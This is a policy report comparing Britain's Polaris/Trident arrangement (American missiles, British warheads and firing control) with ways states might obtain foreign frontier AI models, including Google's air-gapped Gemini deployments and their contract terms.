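# Supplied models, national safeguards: the Polaris and Trident division of labour applied to frontier AI

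## The Polaris arrangement and the parts of an AI system

The Polaris Sales Agreement is a 1963 treaty under which the United States supplies Britain with ballistic missiles but not their nuclear warheads. It first covered Polaris, a submarine-launched missile, and now covers its successor, Trident. Britain builds the warheads and submarines itself, and only the British prime minister can authorise their use. Britain therefore depends on a foreign supplier for a main part of its nuclear force but decides for itself whether to fire. A similar division is conceivable for artificial intelligence (AI), where a small number of mostly American companies make the most capable systems. An American company would supply a general model, and the recipient state would add its own training, safeguards and data centres. How closely this would resemble Britain's position with Trident depends on how each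 technology can be divided into parts.

### Missile, warhead and submarine

The missile carries the warhead to its target. The version in service, Trident II D5, is a rocket launched from a submerged submarine. The Arms Control Association, an American research group, estimates its range at between 7,400 and 12,000 kilometres. The American company Lockheed Martin makes and refurbishes it in the United States. The warhead is the nuclear explosive, and AWE, a public body under the Ministry of Defence, designs and makes Britain's in Berkshire. The submarine hides the missiles at sea and launches them. Britain has four Vanguard-class submarines, with at least one on patrol at any time. BAE Systems is building their replacements at Barrow-in-Furness, and Rolls-Royce makes the reactors in Derby.

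According to the UK government's *Delivering the UK's Nuclear Deterrent as a National Endeavour* (2024), British submarines load their missiles at Kings Bay, Georgia, from a pool shared by the British and US navies, and the warheads are added later at the Clyde naval base in Scotland. The government writes only that Britain "accesses" this pool. *The United Kingdom*, a country profile from the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), states that Britain leases the missiles from a pool of 58 and does not own them.

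The American and British parts of the system are not fully separate. Besides the missile, the United States supplies supporting equipment inside the submarine, shore equipment and training. The Arms Control Association describes the British warhead as similar to the American W76. Its replacement, Astraea, is a British design, but Britain is developing it in parallel with a new American warhead. A separate 1958 treaty lets the two countries exchange nuclear materials, information and non-nuclear components. In *Britain’s Nuclear Subservience*, Dombey argues that Britain's dependence extends beyond the rented missiles to the British-built warhead.

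Defenders of the arrangement respond by separating control over use from reliance on long-term support, as the UK Defence Journal does in *What is Operational Independence, and Why is Trident Considered Operationally Independent*. Operational independence is the ability to use a system without the supplier's consent at the moment of use. The journal argues that Britain has it because the chain of command is British, the missiles carry no American lock, and a submarine at sea needs no outside help to fire. Supply dependence is reliance on the supplier for the parts, repairs and updates that keep a system useful over time, and Britain plainly has that too. The journal estimates that Trident would take several years to degrade without American support, "perhaps a decade or more", but cites no evidence for the figure.

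Britain is also entering an arrangement of the opposite kind with the United States. It is buying at least twelve F-35A jets that could carry American nuclear bombs in a crisis. British pilots will fly them, but the UK government's booklet *The UK’s nuclear deterrent* (August 2026) states that the weapons "would remain under US control". Bowen explains in *The UK’s return to ‘the sub-strategic nuclear game’* that the bombs stay in American custody until Washington releases them.

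### How a frontier model is made and used

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given date. Making one begins with training. Engineers run an enormous quantity of text and other material through a network of adjustable numbers, and a program repeatedly alters those numbers so that the network gets better at predicting what comes next. The finished numbers, called weights, are stored as a very large computer file. Anyone with that file and enough chips can run the model.

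The scale required puts this beyond most states. *Sovereign AI in a Hybrid World* (Chavez, 2024) reports that GPT-4, then the most advanced public model from the American company OpenAI, had about 1.8 trillion weights and was trained on about 13 trillion tokens, a token being roughly a word. Singapore's first national models, SEA-LION, had at most 7 billion weights and were trained on 980 billion tokens. The larger SEA-LION model therefore had about 1/250 as many weights as GPT-4, which frontier models have long since surpassed.

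Few states would build a model from nothing if they could avoid it. This report uses "base model" to mean the general model that a supplier provides, before a recipient state adapts it. Fine-tuning is further training of an existing model on a smaller set of data, to change its behaviour or add knowledge. For the second SEA-LION, the Singaporean team took a model from the American company Meta, trained it further on Southeast Asian text, and then taught it to follow instructions in the region's languages. Chavez also gives an example of why a government might care what goes into a model. In 2023 Taiwan's national academy released a trial model that gave the date as 1 October, China's national day, when a user asked about National Day. Training data from China probably contributed to the error.

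The safety layer is the set of refusals, filters, monitoring and access rules that limit what a deployed model will do. Developers train refusals into the weights themselves, while filters, monitoring and access rules are ordinary software and procedures around the model. A state that holds the weights can change all of these, whereas one that only uses the model can change only what the supplier allows.

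The last part is deployment, which means running the model for users and includes the data centres, software and staff needed to do so. The forms of deployment differ mainly in who controls the computers. With hosted access, the model runs on computers that its supplier controls, so the supplier can end the service. An air-gapped installation runs on the customer's premises with no connection to the supplier or the internet. The developer of an open-weight model publishes the weights for anyone to download, run and alter, and no one can recall the copies.

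### Three ways to divide the work

Nothing in an AI system is obviously "the missile". At least three divisions have some claim to the comparison.

| Supplied from abroad (the missile) | Built at home (the warhead) | Where the system runs (the submarine) |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | Fine-tuning and safety layer | National data centre |
| Chips and cloud computing | National model | National data centre or the supplier's cloud |
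| Hosted model | National data and applications | The supplier's data centre |

In the first division, where the base model is the missile, the supplier makes the part that takes the most money and machinery, and the recipient makes the part most directly affected by national law, language and security. The recipient's part can be cheap. Taiwan budgeted $7.4 million for TAIDE, which it built by training Meta's open-weight Llama models on Taiwanese government and media data. But while a warhead and a missile are separate objects until they are joined on the Clyde, fine-tuning usually changes the weights the supplier trained. The supplier must therefore either do the fine-tuning itself on the recipient's instructions, rather as if the Americans assembled the British warhead, or hand over the weights.

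Treating chips and cloud computing as the missile has a different appeal, because chips are physical, few firms can make the best ones, and a buyer can take delivery of them as Britain takes delivery of missiles. Computing capacity is also scarce outside the United States and China, which together hold more than 90 per cent of the world's AI data-centre capacity, according to the Tony Blair Institute's *Sovereignty in the Age of AI*. In a modest example of this division, France spent about $44 million to fit some 1,500 American chips into Jean Zay, a state-owned supercomputer. A state that rents cloud computing has less control, because the provider keeps the machines. When American firms announced large investments in British data centres in 2025, Tech Policy Press' *Britain Doesn’t Need a $1 Trillion Company* described the result as "formalizing dependency". This division also requires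 the most from the recipient, which must train a capable model of its own and so could not have agreed to stay out of frontier development.

Under the third division, the recipient connects its own records and applications to a model that the supplier hosts, and never receives the model itself. This can be called a Polaris arrangement because the national part is the one citizens and officials use, and because the recipient can move to each new version without buying chips or hiring a team to run it. Much existing cooperation has roughly this shape, and the Bennett School's *Navigating AI Sovereignty* (2025) criticises partnerships that work as access agreements and do little to build British capability. In nuclear terms, though, the arrangement looks more like the F-35A than Trident, because the recipient provides the aircraft and the pilot while the supplier keeps custody of the nuclear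 weapons.

### Why anyone would want such an arrangement

One reason is a possible bargain. If other countries ask a state not to build its own frontier AI, whether to slow a race or to limit the number of places where an accident could happen, that state gives up a means of looking after itself and may want assured supply in return. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) describes two proposals with this structure. Under O'Keefe's "Chips for Peace", participating states would regulate frontier development at home, share the benefits of AI broadly, and together restrict essential inputs to states outside the scheme. The "NPT+" proposed by Emery-Xu and colleagues, named after the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, would combine limited proliferation of advanced AI with norms of use and a mechanism for sharing benefits. A promise to share benefits is weaker than a promise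 to deliver a particular model, so a state considering the bargain would want to know which it was being offered.

The other reason is that most states will depend on foreign models whether or not anyone asks them to abstain. Even before any allied government had lost access, PoliticsHome was asking what would follow if an American president decided to "pull the plug" on British use of American technology. In June 2026 an American order led Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, to withdraw its two newest models from all customers. Within days Key made the comparison with Trident in the New Statesman, in *What Trump’s Anthropic AI ban means for Britain*. She wrote that Britain already relies deeply on the United States for the technical support and political backing of its nuclear force. With AI, she had the further worry that Britain and similar countries might find themselves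 "locked out of certain technologies entirely". Her comparison concerns only dependence, and she does not consider whether Britain could copy the other half of the Trident arrangement, which leaves the missiles in British hands.

British policy writers have since disagreed about how much control is worth pursuing. IPPR's *Locked in*, a think-tank study of November 2026, identifies one camp that would accept dependence and negotiate the best access it can, and another that would spread Britain's reliance across more countries and make others rely on British technology. IPPR favours pooling capability with other middle powers. Tinline (2026), in *UK’s armed forces can keep control of their AI kill switch*, is more hopeful about defence, arguing that Britain can develop AI without giving up either its autonomy or the American alliance. In remarks to parliamentarians reported by the University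 of Oxford, Robert Trager asked whether Britain has "reliable, sovereign access" to frontier AI. Trident suggests that reliability and sovereignty should be considered separately, because Britain has sovereign control over firing but depends on the alliance for parts and repairs.

### What nuclear analogies can and cannot do

People in this field have long compared AI with nuclear weapons, and critics have attacked the comparison for nearly as long. Hatz reviewed 43 studies that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history, found by searching academic databases and the web. They fall into four groups: the early years of a new technology, international security, international institutions and agreements, and domestic safety regulation. The most popular model is the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites.

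The objections Hatz collects are substantial. Nuclear weapons are a narrow class of military equipment, whereas AI has uses across the whole economy. Governments controlled nuclear technology from early on, but private companies lead in AI. Software changes fast, and inspectors cannot count it as they count uranium. AI has also had no event like Hiroshima, which showed everyone how bad the danger was. Drawing lessons from nuclear history is also difficult because no one can rerun it with different choices.

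Hatz nevertheless concludes that the analogy is useful, because many of its uses don't require the two technologies to be alike. It provides concepts, such as mutual assured destruction, which Hendrycks and colleagues adapted to a world in which rivals can sabotage each other's AI projects. It widens the range of proposals that people will take seriously. It also provides warnings, such as the failure of the Baruch Plan of 1946, which would have put dangerous nuclear work under an international body. The Soviet Union rejected the plan as a scheme to preserve American dominance. Hatz also considers it a lesson to find that a successful nuclear policy would fail for AI.

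That last use is the most relevant one here. Hatz's review doesn't discuss any supply arrangement like Polaris or Trident, and the studies it covers mostly concern rivals, inspectors and regulators, not an ally that buys part of a weapon. But it cites Sastry and colleagues on the release of trained weights, a route to proliferation with no direct nuclear parallel, and this is a reason for caution in extending the Polaris model. Anyone with a file of weights can copy it overnight, which a navy cannot do with a Trident missile. A supplier that hands over weights therefore gives away more than one missile's worth of capability and has more reason to refuse.

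### Five questions for every case

Since "sovereign AI" can describe almost any of these arrangements, it is more informative to ask the same questions of each.

1. Who holds the supplied item? Once a British submarine has loaded its missiles, they are physically in British hands, and this matters more than whether lawyers call the arrangement a lease. For AI the item is usually the weights, and the thing to find out is whose computers they are on.

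2. Can the recipient use it without the supplier's consent? Possession helps, but a supplier could build a lock into what it delivers. Some nuclear weapons have "permissive action links", coded locks that prevent unauthorised use, and Hatz notes that researchers have discussed an equivalent for AI. A state might have the weights in its own building and still need a foreign key.

3. How long does it stay useful if supply stops? Missiles age as their parts wear out, and Britain has joined an American programme that SIPRI expects to keep Trident in service until 2042. Weights do not wear out. They lose value because better models appear, including in the hands of adversaries, and because the software around them needs repair.

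4. Does the recipient get the version the supplier itself uses? The two navies draw on one pool of Trident missiles, so an inferior export model is not an issue. An AI company can sell one model and keep a stronger one. Governments can come between them as well: RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier* describes an American executive order of June 2026 that provides for a voluntary government preview of certain models before any other trusted partner sees them.

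5. What does the recipient build, and how much does the whole depend on that part? Without the British warhead, a Trident missile in a British submarine has no nuclear explosive to deliver. A base model without national fine-tuning still writes code, answers questions and analyses documents, perhaps with a poorer grasp of the local language. A recipient whose contribution the supplier could do without has much less to bargain with.

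## What the Polaris Sales Agreement of 1963 promised each side

### From Skybolt to Nassau

By the early 1960s Britain could build its own nuclear weapons but was running short of ways to deliver them. The UK government dates its first operational weapon, the Blue Danube bomb carried by the Royal Air Force's V-bombers, to 1956. British scientists tested hydrogen bombs from 1957. According to The Economist's *British nukes are utterly reliant on America* (2026), the United States signed the 1958 agreement on nuclear cooperation only after the shock of the Soviet Sputnik satellite, and once Britain had shown that it could build a hydrogen bomb.

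The bombers needed a weapon they could release from outside Soviet air defences. The British government was counting on Skybolt, an air-launched ballistic missile that the United States was developing and had agreed to share. Skybolt was to be Britain's main deterrent, according to *Polaris A-3P*, an online guide from the Federation of American Scientists. Skybolt's cancellation in 1962 therefore left Britain with warheads but no modern missile. That December, Prime Minister Harold Macmillan raised the problem with President John F. Kennedy at Nassau, in the Bahamas, and Kennedy agreed to sell Britain Polaris missiles instead.

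Polaris came with looser restrictions than the American Thor missiles that the RAF operated on British soil from 1958 to 1963. Thor was under dual-key control, so neither country could launch the missiles alone, as Rear Admiral John Gower, a former nuclear policy official at the Ministry of Defence, recounts in *United Kingdom* (2019). Polaris had no second key, but it came with a political condition. The Nassau statement assigned the British submarines to NATO and committed them to the defence of the alliance, except where the British government decided that "supreme national interests" were at stake. Since Britain alone would judge when that exception applied, the condition shaped the purpose of the force more than it limited control over it.

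The Nassau agreement also included a plan for a multilateral NATO nuclear force, which might have made the missile sale depend on a much more complicated project. On the day the two governments signed the Polaris Sales Agreement, US Secretary of State Rusk (1963) confirmed in writing that the United States would supply the missiles even if other parts of the plan failed. NATO never created the force, and the sale went ahead.

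### What the United States undertook

The treaty, published in the UK Government's *Polaris Sales Agreement* (1963), dates from 6 April 1963. Article I required the United States to provide, and Britain to buy, Polaris missiles "less warheads", with equipment and supporting services. Article III covered the missiles and their guidance units, launching and handling gear, fire-control systems that prepare a missile for its target, submarine navigation systems, test equipment and spare parts. Britain would also receive training for its crews and contractors, and the use of American missile ranges. Britain could decide what types and quantities it needed "from time to time", while officials from both countries settled the configurations and delivery dates.

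The same article required the United States to hand over its latest technical documentation, in enough detail for Britain to install, operate and maintain everything it bought. Britain could get manufacturing documentation only in individual cases, and only as far as maintenance, repair and modification required. Article XIII added a royalty-free right to use these documents and the inventions behind them for those purposes, so far as the American government could grant it without becoming liable to a private owner. Britain could therefore expect to make replacement parts, but the agreement gave it no right to start its own Polaris production line.

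Article VI protected Britain against receiving an inferior export version. American factories had to build the British missiles to the same documentation and quality standards as the US Navy's, on the same production lines and under contracts with the same terms. Under Article VII, American inspectors would check both navies' missiles in the same way. A British officer could observe and advise but could not delay an inspection or overrule its result. If a fault was found after delivery, the United States had to use its "best endeavors" to have it corrected, and Britain would pay whatever a warranty did not cover.

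Article IV required each government to make its future developments of the Polaris weapon system, including any modifications, available to the other in the areas that Article III lists. A buyer of fast-changing technology would value such a clause highly because it gives access to improvements made after the sale. But the clause covered only developments "relating to the Polaris Weapon System", so if the Americans replaced Polaris with a different missile, Britain would have to ask for it.

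Article XII grants Britain's most generous rights, but they apply to only a small part of the programme. When Britain paid for research, design or engineering to meet its own special requirements, it received a royalty-free and irrevocable licence to use the resulting inventions and technical information for governmental purposes anywhere in the world. It could also choose manufacturers to reproduce the items. The United States had to supply the necessary documents and try to persuade American firms to lend engineers or provide training. After a quarrel with Washington, Britain could therefore have gone on making launch equipment commissioned to its own requirements, for example, but it had no comparable right to the missile.

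### What Britain undertook

Britain's largest obligation, under Article V, was to provide the rest of the system, meaning the submarines and the warheads. The two governments would coordinate closely so that the parts would fit. The United States would share information about the hull, machinery and equipment of its own submarines only as far as a "satisfactory interface" required. The article authorises neither the sale of American nuclear propulsion plants nor any exchange of information about them. Britain built the submarines, including their reactors, to its own design. Each country could keep much of its work secret because the engineers only had to agree on the points where British and American equipment met.

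Article XI gave Britain a favourable price. Britain paid the normal cost of missiles and equipment from the joint production run, plus 5 per cent of the contract price towards what the United States spent on research and development from the start of 1963. It also paid the full cost of any work done specially for it. Britain paid in dollars, every quarter and in advance of the bills, into a trust fund that the American project officer administered. Article VIII also required Britain to cover the United States against losses from unusually hazardous risks connected with the missiles and equipment it had bought.

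Under Article XIV, Britain needs prior American consent to transfer the missiles, equipment or related information to anyone, or to let anyone use or have access to them, except British officials, nationals and firms working on the programme. Britain must also protect classified material about as strictly as the United States does. These terms limit who may handle the supplied items, but no article requires Britain to get American permission at the time it uses the missiles.

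### The people who ran it

Because the programme was complicated, the agreement sets up joint management as well as listing obligations. Under Article II, each government, acting through the US Navy or the Admiralty, appoints a project officer with direct authority over its share of the programme. Each project officer sends liaison staff to the other's office. A Joint Steering Task Group advises both officers, particularly on equipment modified for British needs and on the interfaces between the two countries' parts. It meets about every three months, alternately in Britain and the United States, and may include scientists, industrialists and other officials. The project officers must also report jointly to their governments by 1 July each year on progress, schedules and costs.

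FAS describes a second joint group for the re-entry system, the part of the missile that carries the warhead back through the atmosphere. The British warhead had to fit inside that system, survive the flight and explode at the right moment. Contract managers could not have settled these matters by letter. Among British companies, Vickers had contracts for the launching system, GEC for fire control and test instruments, and two shipyards for the submarines.

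### No exit clause, and no guarantee

The treaty has no article on termination. In 1987 the British defence secretary asked how firmly the United States was bound to go on helping and how easily it could stop. The UK Ministry of Defence's *UK Nuclear Defence Policy and Weapons Plan 1987* (1987), a declassified memo, advised that the Polaris agreement created continuing obligations in international law, "as tight as the UK could reasonably expect". It judged that Britain did better under the agreement than it would have done under the ordinary rules for American arms sales. But there could be "no guarantee" that the United States would continue the arrangement if it thought its own interests were suffering, or if it judged British capabilities and commitments insufficient.

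Chatham House's *The UK’s nuclear deterrent relies on US support* (2025) raises a related risk, that a president might ignore the obligations or threaten to do so as leverage. Because the treaty has no exit clause, ignoring them would breach international law, but the treaty gives Britain no way to make an American depot service a missile.

The companion agreement of 1958 had looser terms. When the ministry wrote its memo, either side could end it with a year's notice; the two governments extended it indefinitely in 2024. The memo shows that American help under the agreement also depended on what Britain could do for itself. When Britain stopped nuclear testing in the 1960s, the United States cut its support back to basic technology. It restored and widened the exchanges after Britain resumed testing. Britain completed the warhead for Chevaline, a British upgrade to Polaris, and proved advanced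 designs in underground tests. This work gave it what the official called "the key to unlock" the nuclear side of Trident.

Britain's own work therefore had a value beyond the warheads it produced, because it persuaded the Americans that Britain was worth sharing with. But the official wrote in the memo that the United States had never depended on British nuclear help to any significant extent, and that no single British contribution could have served as a bargaining counter. British scientists were still useful. A former arms-control official quoted in The Economist recalls that American weapons laboratories welcomed a British opinion when they disagreed with each other.

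### What the extension to Trident changed

The extension to Trident kept the terms of the Polaris sale but required new American decisions. The two governments first amended the treaty in 1980 so that Britain could buy the Trident I missile. When the United States then chose to develop Trident II, Britain asked in March 1982 to switch so that it would keep the same missile as its ally, according to the US Navy's *Polaris Sales Agreement*. The formal record is the UK Government's *Exchange of Notes between the Government of the United Kingdom* (1983). Under the 1963 text, Britain receives the documents, spares and equipment to maintain its Polaris missiles itself, whereas Trident missiles return to Kings Bay for scheduled servicing. Gower writes that Britain has "title" to 58 missile bodies within the American inventory, which is a stronger claim than the lease that SIPRI and others describe.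 On either account, most of them are on American soil at any given time.

The two programmes have since grown closer. In 2006 the governments agreed to keep their next submarines compatible, and they now share a missile compartment design. The Campaign for Nuclear Disarmament (CND, 2026) reports that Lockheed Martin has developed the navigation subsystem for Britain's new Dreadnought submarines in the United States, and that another American company, General Dynamics, is responsible for fire control on both navies' submarines. CND opposes British nuclear weapons and has a reason to stress these facts, but they are consistent with the 1963 treaty, which assigned navigation and fire control to the United States.

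### How Britain can fire without permission

The House of Commons Defence Committee's *The Future of the UK's Strategic Nuclear Deterrent* (2006) contrasts France, which chose independence of acquisition, with Britain, which chose independence of operation at a much lower cost. The committee asked the Ministry of Defence to answer the charge that the British force was not truly independent. The ministry replied in the UK Government's *The Future of the UK's Strategic Nuclear Deterrent* (2006) that Trident was "fully operationally independent" of the United States or any other state. The order to fire would travel over British equipment in British codes.

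In Gower's more detailed account, the prime minister takes advice from a few ministers and officials and chooses among prepared options. The message identifies the targets and sets the date and time of launch. It goes out from one of several secure sites, the main one being a bunker under the Ministry of Defence in London. The prime minister authenticates the message, and two authorised operators handle it together at every later stage. British transmitters can send it by several routes and frequencies at once, in case an enemy has destroyed or jammed some of them. The submarine does not reply, because a transmission could reveal its position.

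In peacetime the submarine on patrol is at several days' notice to fire, and its missiles have no targets loaded. The prime minister can shorten that notice in a crisis. Targeting information may already be on board, or London can send it. Once launched, the missile works out its position from its own movements (inertial guidance) and corrects this by sighting the stars. It does not use GPS, so the United States could not disable it by switching GPS off.

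The British system also has no coded locks, known as permissive action links. Gower connects their absence to Britain's plans in case its government is destroyed. Each new prime minister writes a secret letter to the commander of each missile submarine, with instructions for that event. A commander may open it only after a long series of checks suggests that a devastating attack has taken place. The letter is useful only if the submarine already carries everything needed for a launch, so a lock that required a code from London or Washington would defeat the plan.

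This reasoning is some of the best public evidence for operational independence, because it gives a military reason for leaving out the locks and does not rest only on official assurances. Most of the other evidence comes from people inside the system, and the public cannot check it by inspecting a missile for hidden controls. The Economist, which is otherwise sceptical about British independence, reports a naval officer's view that Britain can fire "completely independently".

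### What would fail if support ended

Questions about the supply of Britain's missiles are often answered with statements about who controls their firing. In November 2024 an MP asked what the government would do to reduce reliance on the United States for testing, maintaining and replacing missiles. The UK Defence Journal reported that the minister began by saying the deterrent was "completely operationally independent". That can be true even if Britain is badly exposed on testing, maintenance and replacement.

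If the United States withdrew all its support tomorrow, a British submarine already at sea could still fire its missiles. Britain would first lose access to Kings Bay, so it could not collect more missiles from the pool, exchange those it had or send them for servicing, which Chatham House says they need every few years. It would also lose American help with test firings. It could keep running the American-made launch, navigation and fire-control equipment in its submarines until spares ran out or a fault developed that British engineers could not fix.

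The warheads would deteriorate on a different timetable. Britain relies on the United States for tritium, a form of hydrogen that increases the power of the explosion. Half of it decays in about twelve years, so warheads need fresh supplies. Britain also buys the aeroshells that protect its warheads during re-entry. The Economist cites research by the Nuclear Information Service, a British group, that found the United States sent Britain 955 non-nuclear parts for nuclear weapons between 2020 and 2023. These may have included interstage materials, which carry radiation from the first part of a thermonuclear explosion to the second. Jeffrey Lewis, an American weapons specialist, told the magazine that as far as he knew Britain could not make them.

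Estimates of how long the whole force would last vary widely. The shortest comes from the Trident Commission, which reported in July 2014. BASIC's *The Trident Commission* describes an independent inquiry led by three senior politicians from the main British parties, two of them former defence secretaries, with a former head of the armed forces among its members. The commission wrote that if the United States withdrew its cooperation completely, the British capability would "probably have a life expectancy measured in months rather than years", as quoted in a news story archived by News Sniffer. At least one retelling omits the "probably". BASIC's *UK’s nuclear deterrent entirely dependent on the US* summarises a Guardian article in which the force would last "months at best".

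Twelve years later The Economist gave a longer estimate, reasoning that Britain could keep one boatload of missiles at sea and another ready to relieve it, which "could buy a few years". Gower says a British submarine carries eight missiles, so two boatloads would be sixteen of Britain's 58. In RUSI's *UK urged to prepare for Donald Trump halting Trident partnership* (2025), a commentator likewise expected Britain to have missiles in reserve after a cut-off, but thought it would eventually have to make new ones with a partner, at "excruciating" cost.

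A few years is the easiest of these estimates to defend, because it matches the interval at which missiles go back for servicing. The UK Defence Journal's "perhaps a decade or more" looks optimistic unless Britain could service the missiles itself or was willing to use them long past their service date. A collapse within months would require something else to fail first, such as a piece of fire-control equipment for which Britain had no spare. The estimates may also measure different things, because with only two boatloads of missiles, an accident or a long repair could end continuous patrols while Britain still had working missiles.

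Britain would probably need longer than any of these periods to replace what it had lost. A 2013 government review estimated that a new Trident warhead would take 17 years and a cruise missile warhead 24. Critics contested those figures, and a crash programme could presumably go faster, but Britain has nowhere to test a new design with a nuclear explosion. Dominic Cummings, a former Downing Street adviser, claims that reproducing the American infrastructure would cost more than £100 billion.

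The British government has shown little interest in finding out. In March 2026 Ed Davey, the leader of the Liberal Democrats, told Parliament that Britain must choose between leasing new American missiles and building its own. Dombey reports that the prime minister, Keir Starmer, replied that Davey was proposing a plan without knowing what it would cost or how it would work. According to Chatham House, buying from France might be quicker than building missiles alone, if French missiles could work in British submarines. Britain would then depend on France for its missiles, and a future French president might be no more willing to supply them than an American one.

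## Gemini run inside a government's own data centre

Britain takes possession of a Trident missile when a submarine loads it. The nearest thing on sale for frontier AI is an air-gapped installation of a model whose weights the company keeps secret. Google sells one as part of Google Distributed Cloud (GDC), a package of hardware and software that reproduces much of its public cloud in other people's data centres. Gemini, Google's family of frontier models, became generally available on the air-gapped version on 27 August 2025, according to SiliconANGLE's *Gemini AI lands on Google Distributed Cloud for secure on-premises adoption* (2025). Much of what Google has published about protecting Gemini's weights concerns a different version of GDC, which stays connected to Google, so it is a poor guide to what a defence ministry would get.

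### How Gemini gets into the building

An installation can range from a single server to hundreds of racks, according to Shirodkar (2025), a Google vice-president. Google Cloud's *About Google Distributed Cloud air-gapped* describes the installation steps. Google surveys the site's space, power, cooling and connections, then draws up a design and sends it to a hardware company, which delivers the computers already assembled in racks. Because the finished system cannot download anything, somebody with internet access copies Google's software onto a portable drive and carries it inside. Staff then calculate a checksum, a short code derived from the file's contents. If it differs from the expected code, the file has changed on the way.

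An air-gapped customer still needs Google's engineers for updates, which also arrive on a drive. Google Cloud's *Google Distributed Cloud air-gapped 1.15.1 hotfixes* lists at least 17 rounds of fixes to a single release. One corrected an encryption key mismatch that had made stored data unavailable.

Some customers run GDC themselves or hire a local company to do it, as Malaysia has done with DNeX. But under Google Cloud's *Google Distributed Cloud air-gapped Service Specific Terms*, last changed on 22 April 2026, generative models, including Gemini, are available only as part of a system that Google operates. The customer can send requests to the model through a software interface, but gets no licence to the model itself and may not download any part of it.

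Google also tries to stop customers from copying the weights. In the connected version, the model runs inside a "confidential virtual machine", a sealed software environment that even the computer's administrators should be unable to read. The machine also has to keep proving to Google that nobody has altered its software. According to Google Cloud, it shuts down if it loses contact for more than 30 consecutive minutes, until contact resumes. A government that bought this version would need Google's continuing consent to use a server in its own building.

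Cirrascale, an American cloud company, announced a disconnected version of a similar machine in April 2026. Its chief executive, Dave Driggers, described the protections in an interview for VentureBeat's *Google’s Gemini can now run on a single air-gapped server* (2026). The model's weights are held only in memory that is erased when the power goes off. If someone tampers with the machine, it switches itself off and records the violation, and the customer has to send it back. To get a new version of Gemini, the customer either briefly connects the machine to Google over a private line or swaps it for one with the new version already installed.

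The larger system that governments buy may work differently. Google's terms refer to "storage media" that hold its models, so the weights are probably on disks and would survive a power cut. The terms also rely heavily on rules for the customer's staff. The customer may give access only to people who need it to deploy or maintain the system, and must keep the equipment in secured rooms, log who uses it, restrict external drives and report any breach promptly. SC Media's *Google brings Gemini AI to on-premises data centers* also lists confidential computing among the platform's features, but gives no technical detail.

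In each of these designs, the state has custody of the computers, while Google keeps control of the model running on them. The naval equivalent would be an American missile aboard a British submarine, in a compartment that only an American crew could open.

### Singapore and the Ministry of Defence

Three Singaporean agencies were among the first customers in the world: GovTech, which builds the government's digital services; the Centre for Strategic Infocomm Technologies; and the Home Team Science and Technology Agency, which serves the police and other security services. GovTech's chief executive, Goh Wei Boon, explained in Computer Weekly's *Google Cloud brings on-premise Gemini AI to Singapore* that the agency wanted to process highly sensitive material "in a specific datacentre within our control". An official at the Home Team agency likewise cited data residency, meaning rules about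 which country data must stay in.

These officials were explaining how they would keep Singapore's data at home, which an air-gapped system does well. Keeping the model available if Google or Washington withdrew it is a different problem, and it is the kind Britain has always worried about with Trident.

The largest known British contract is the Ministry of Defence's £400 million award to Google Cloud, announced by the company in September 2025, for a "sovereign cloud" built on the air-gapped version of GDC. Google said it would hire a dedicated UK team to manage it. The system is partly meant to modernise the sharing of classified information between Britain and the United States, according to Government Transformation's *MOD strikes £400m Google Cloud deal to strengthen defence and data security*. A serious quarrel with Washington would therefore defeat part of the system's purpose, even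 if every computer kept working.

Neither Google nor the ministry appears to have confirmed that Gemini runs there. In its announcement, Google promised "advanced AI and machine learning tools", which could mean Gemini or older products for translation or document search. Gemini had been on general release for the platform for about two weeks, so the ministry could have ordered it. A notice on Find a Tender, the UK government's procurement site, is for a smaller offline system with AI models for "local processing of text, video and translation". One aim is to make it easier to move applications from air-gapped GDC to equipment in the field. The notice mentions "readiness and deterrence demonstrations", which suggests a military buyer, but it does not make clear which models the buyer wants.

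Secrecy may explain the gap. Meinhardt, Pava and colleagues (2026) at Stanford University note in *The Commercial Landscape of AI Sovereignty Offerings* that many air-gapped deployments are classified. For now, the contract is good evidence that British defence has bought an air-gapped American cloud, but weak evidence that it runs a frontier model there. The same caution applies to the Australian Department of Defence (2025), which signed a multi-year agreement for Google's air-gapped cloud in December of that year.

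### Which Gemini the customer gets

It is hard to find out which version of Gemini an air-gapped customer can run. Google Cloud's *Available Generative AI models*, the public list for the air-gapped product, contains only two models, both of which convert text into numbers for search and classification. Its *Generative AI overview* gives a limit of 32,000 tokens on what an air-gapped model can consider at once. Neither page names a version of Gemini.

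The connected product is better documented, and Gemini 2.5 Flash is its only listed model. Flash is Google's faster and cheaper line, below the Pro models. For comparison, Google Cloud released hosted versions of Gemini 2.5 Pro in June 2025 and Gemini 3.5 Flash on 19 May 2026, and its *Google models* later added Gemini 3.6 Flash. *New innovations in Google Distributed Cloud* (Sambi, 2026) announced a preview of "the latest Gemini Flash models" for connected customers in April 2026 and said that air-gapped customers already had support, again without version numbers.

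Driggers, who was selling the product, told VentureBeat that Cirrascale's customers would get "full blown Gemini", with nothing missing, but a complete model can still be an older version. The public record suggests that a customer with its own installation gets a Flash model, possibly a generation behind the hosted service. If so, this differs significantly from the Polaris arrangement, under which British missiles came off the same production lines as the US Navy's, and a delay of even some months matters more for a model than for a missile.

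Britain can get newer models sooner if it gives up control of the computers that run them. Google Cloud planned to offer the hosted Gemini 3.5 Flash with processing inside the UK by late June 2026, weeks after the model's release. The data would stay in Britain, but Google would control the computers.

### Google's terms beside the 1963 treaty

Google's published terms are a standard form that allows for amendments, and a defence ministry with £400 million to spend has presumably asked for some. The published terms are still the best public evidence of what Google is willing to promise, and most of their main provisions have a counterpart in the Polaris Sales Agreement.

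| Subject | Polaris Sales Agreement, 1963 | Google's terms for air-gapped GDC, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Duration | The treaty has no article on termination | The software licence lasts only for the subscription |
| What the buyer keeps | Britain buys the missiles | The customer deletes all software and models when the contract ends |
| New versions | Each government makes its later developments of Polaris available to the other | Google provides each general release, and customers who run the platform themselves must install it within 30 days of notice |
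| End of support | No article lets the supplier end support on notice | Google can end maintenance of any software on a year's notice, and of a particular version sooner for security or legal reasons |
| Faults | The United States uses its "best endeavors" to have them corrected | Under a one-year warranty, Google repairs or replaces faulty software, or withdraws it and refunds the customer |
| Technical knowledge | Britain receives enough documentation to install, operate and maintain what it buys | The customer receives operating documentation but may not reverse-engineer the software or models |
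| The buyer's own work | Britain gets an irrevocable licence to use inventions from special work it paid for | Only the customer may use its fine-tuned model, but Google owns the intellectual property |
| Passing it on | Britain needs American consent | The customer may not distribute the software to third parties |
| Rival products | Britain makes no promise to abstain | The customer may not use the service or its outputs to build similar models |

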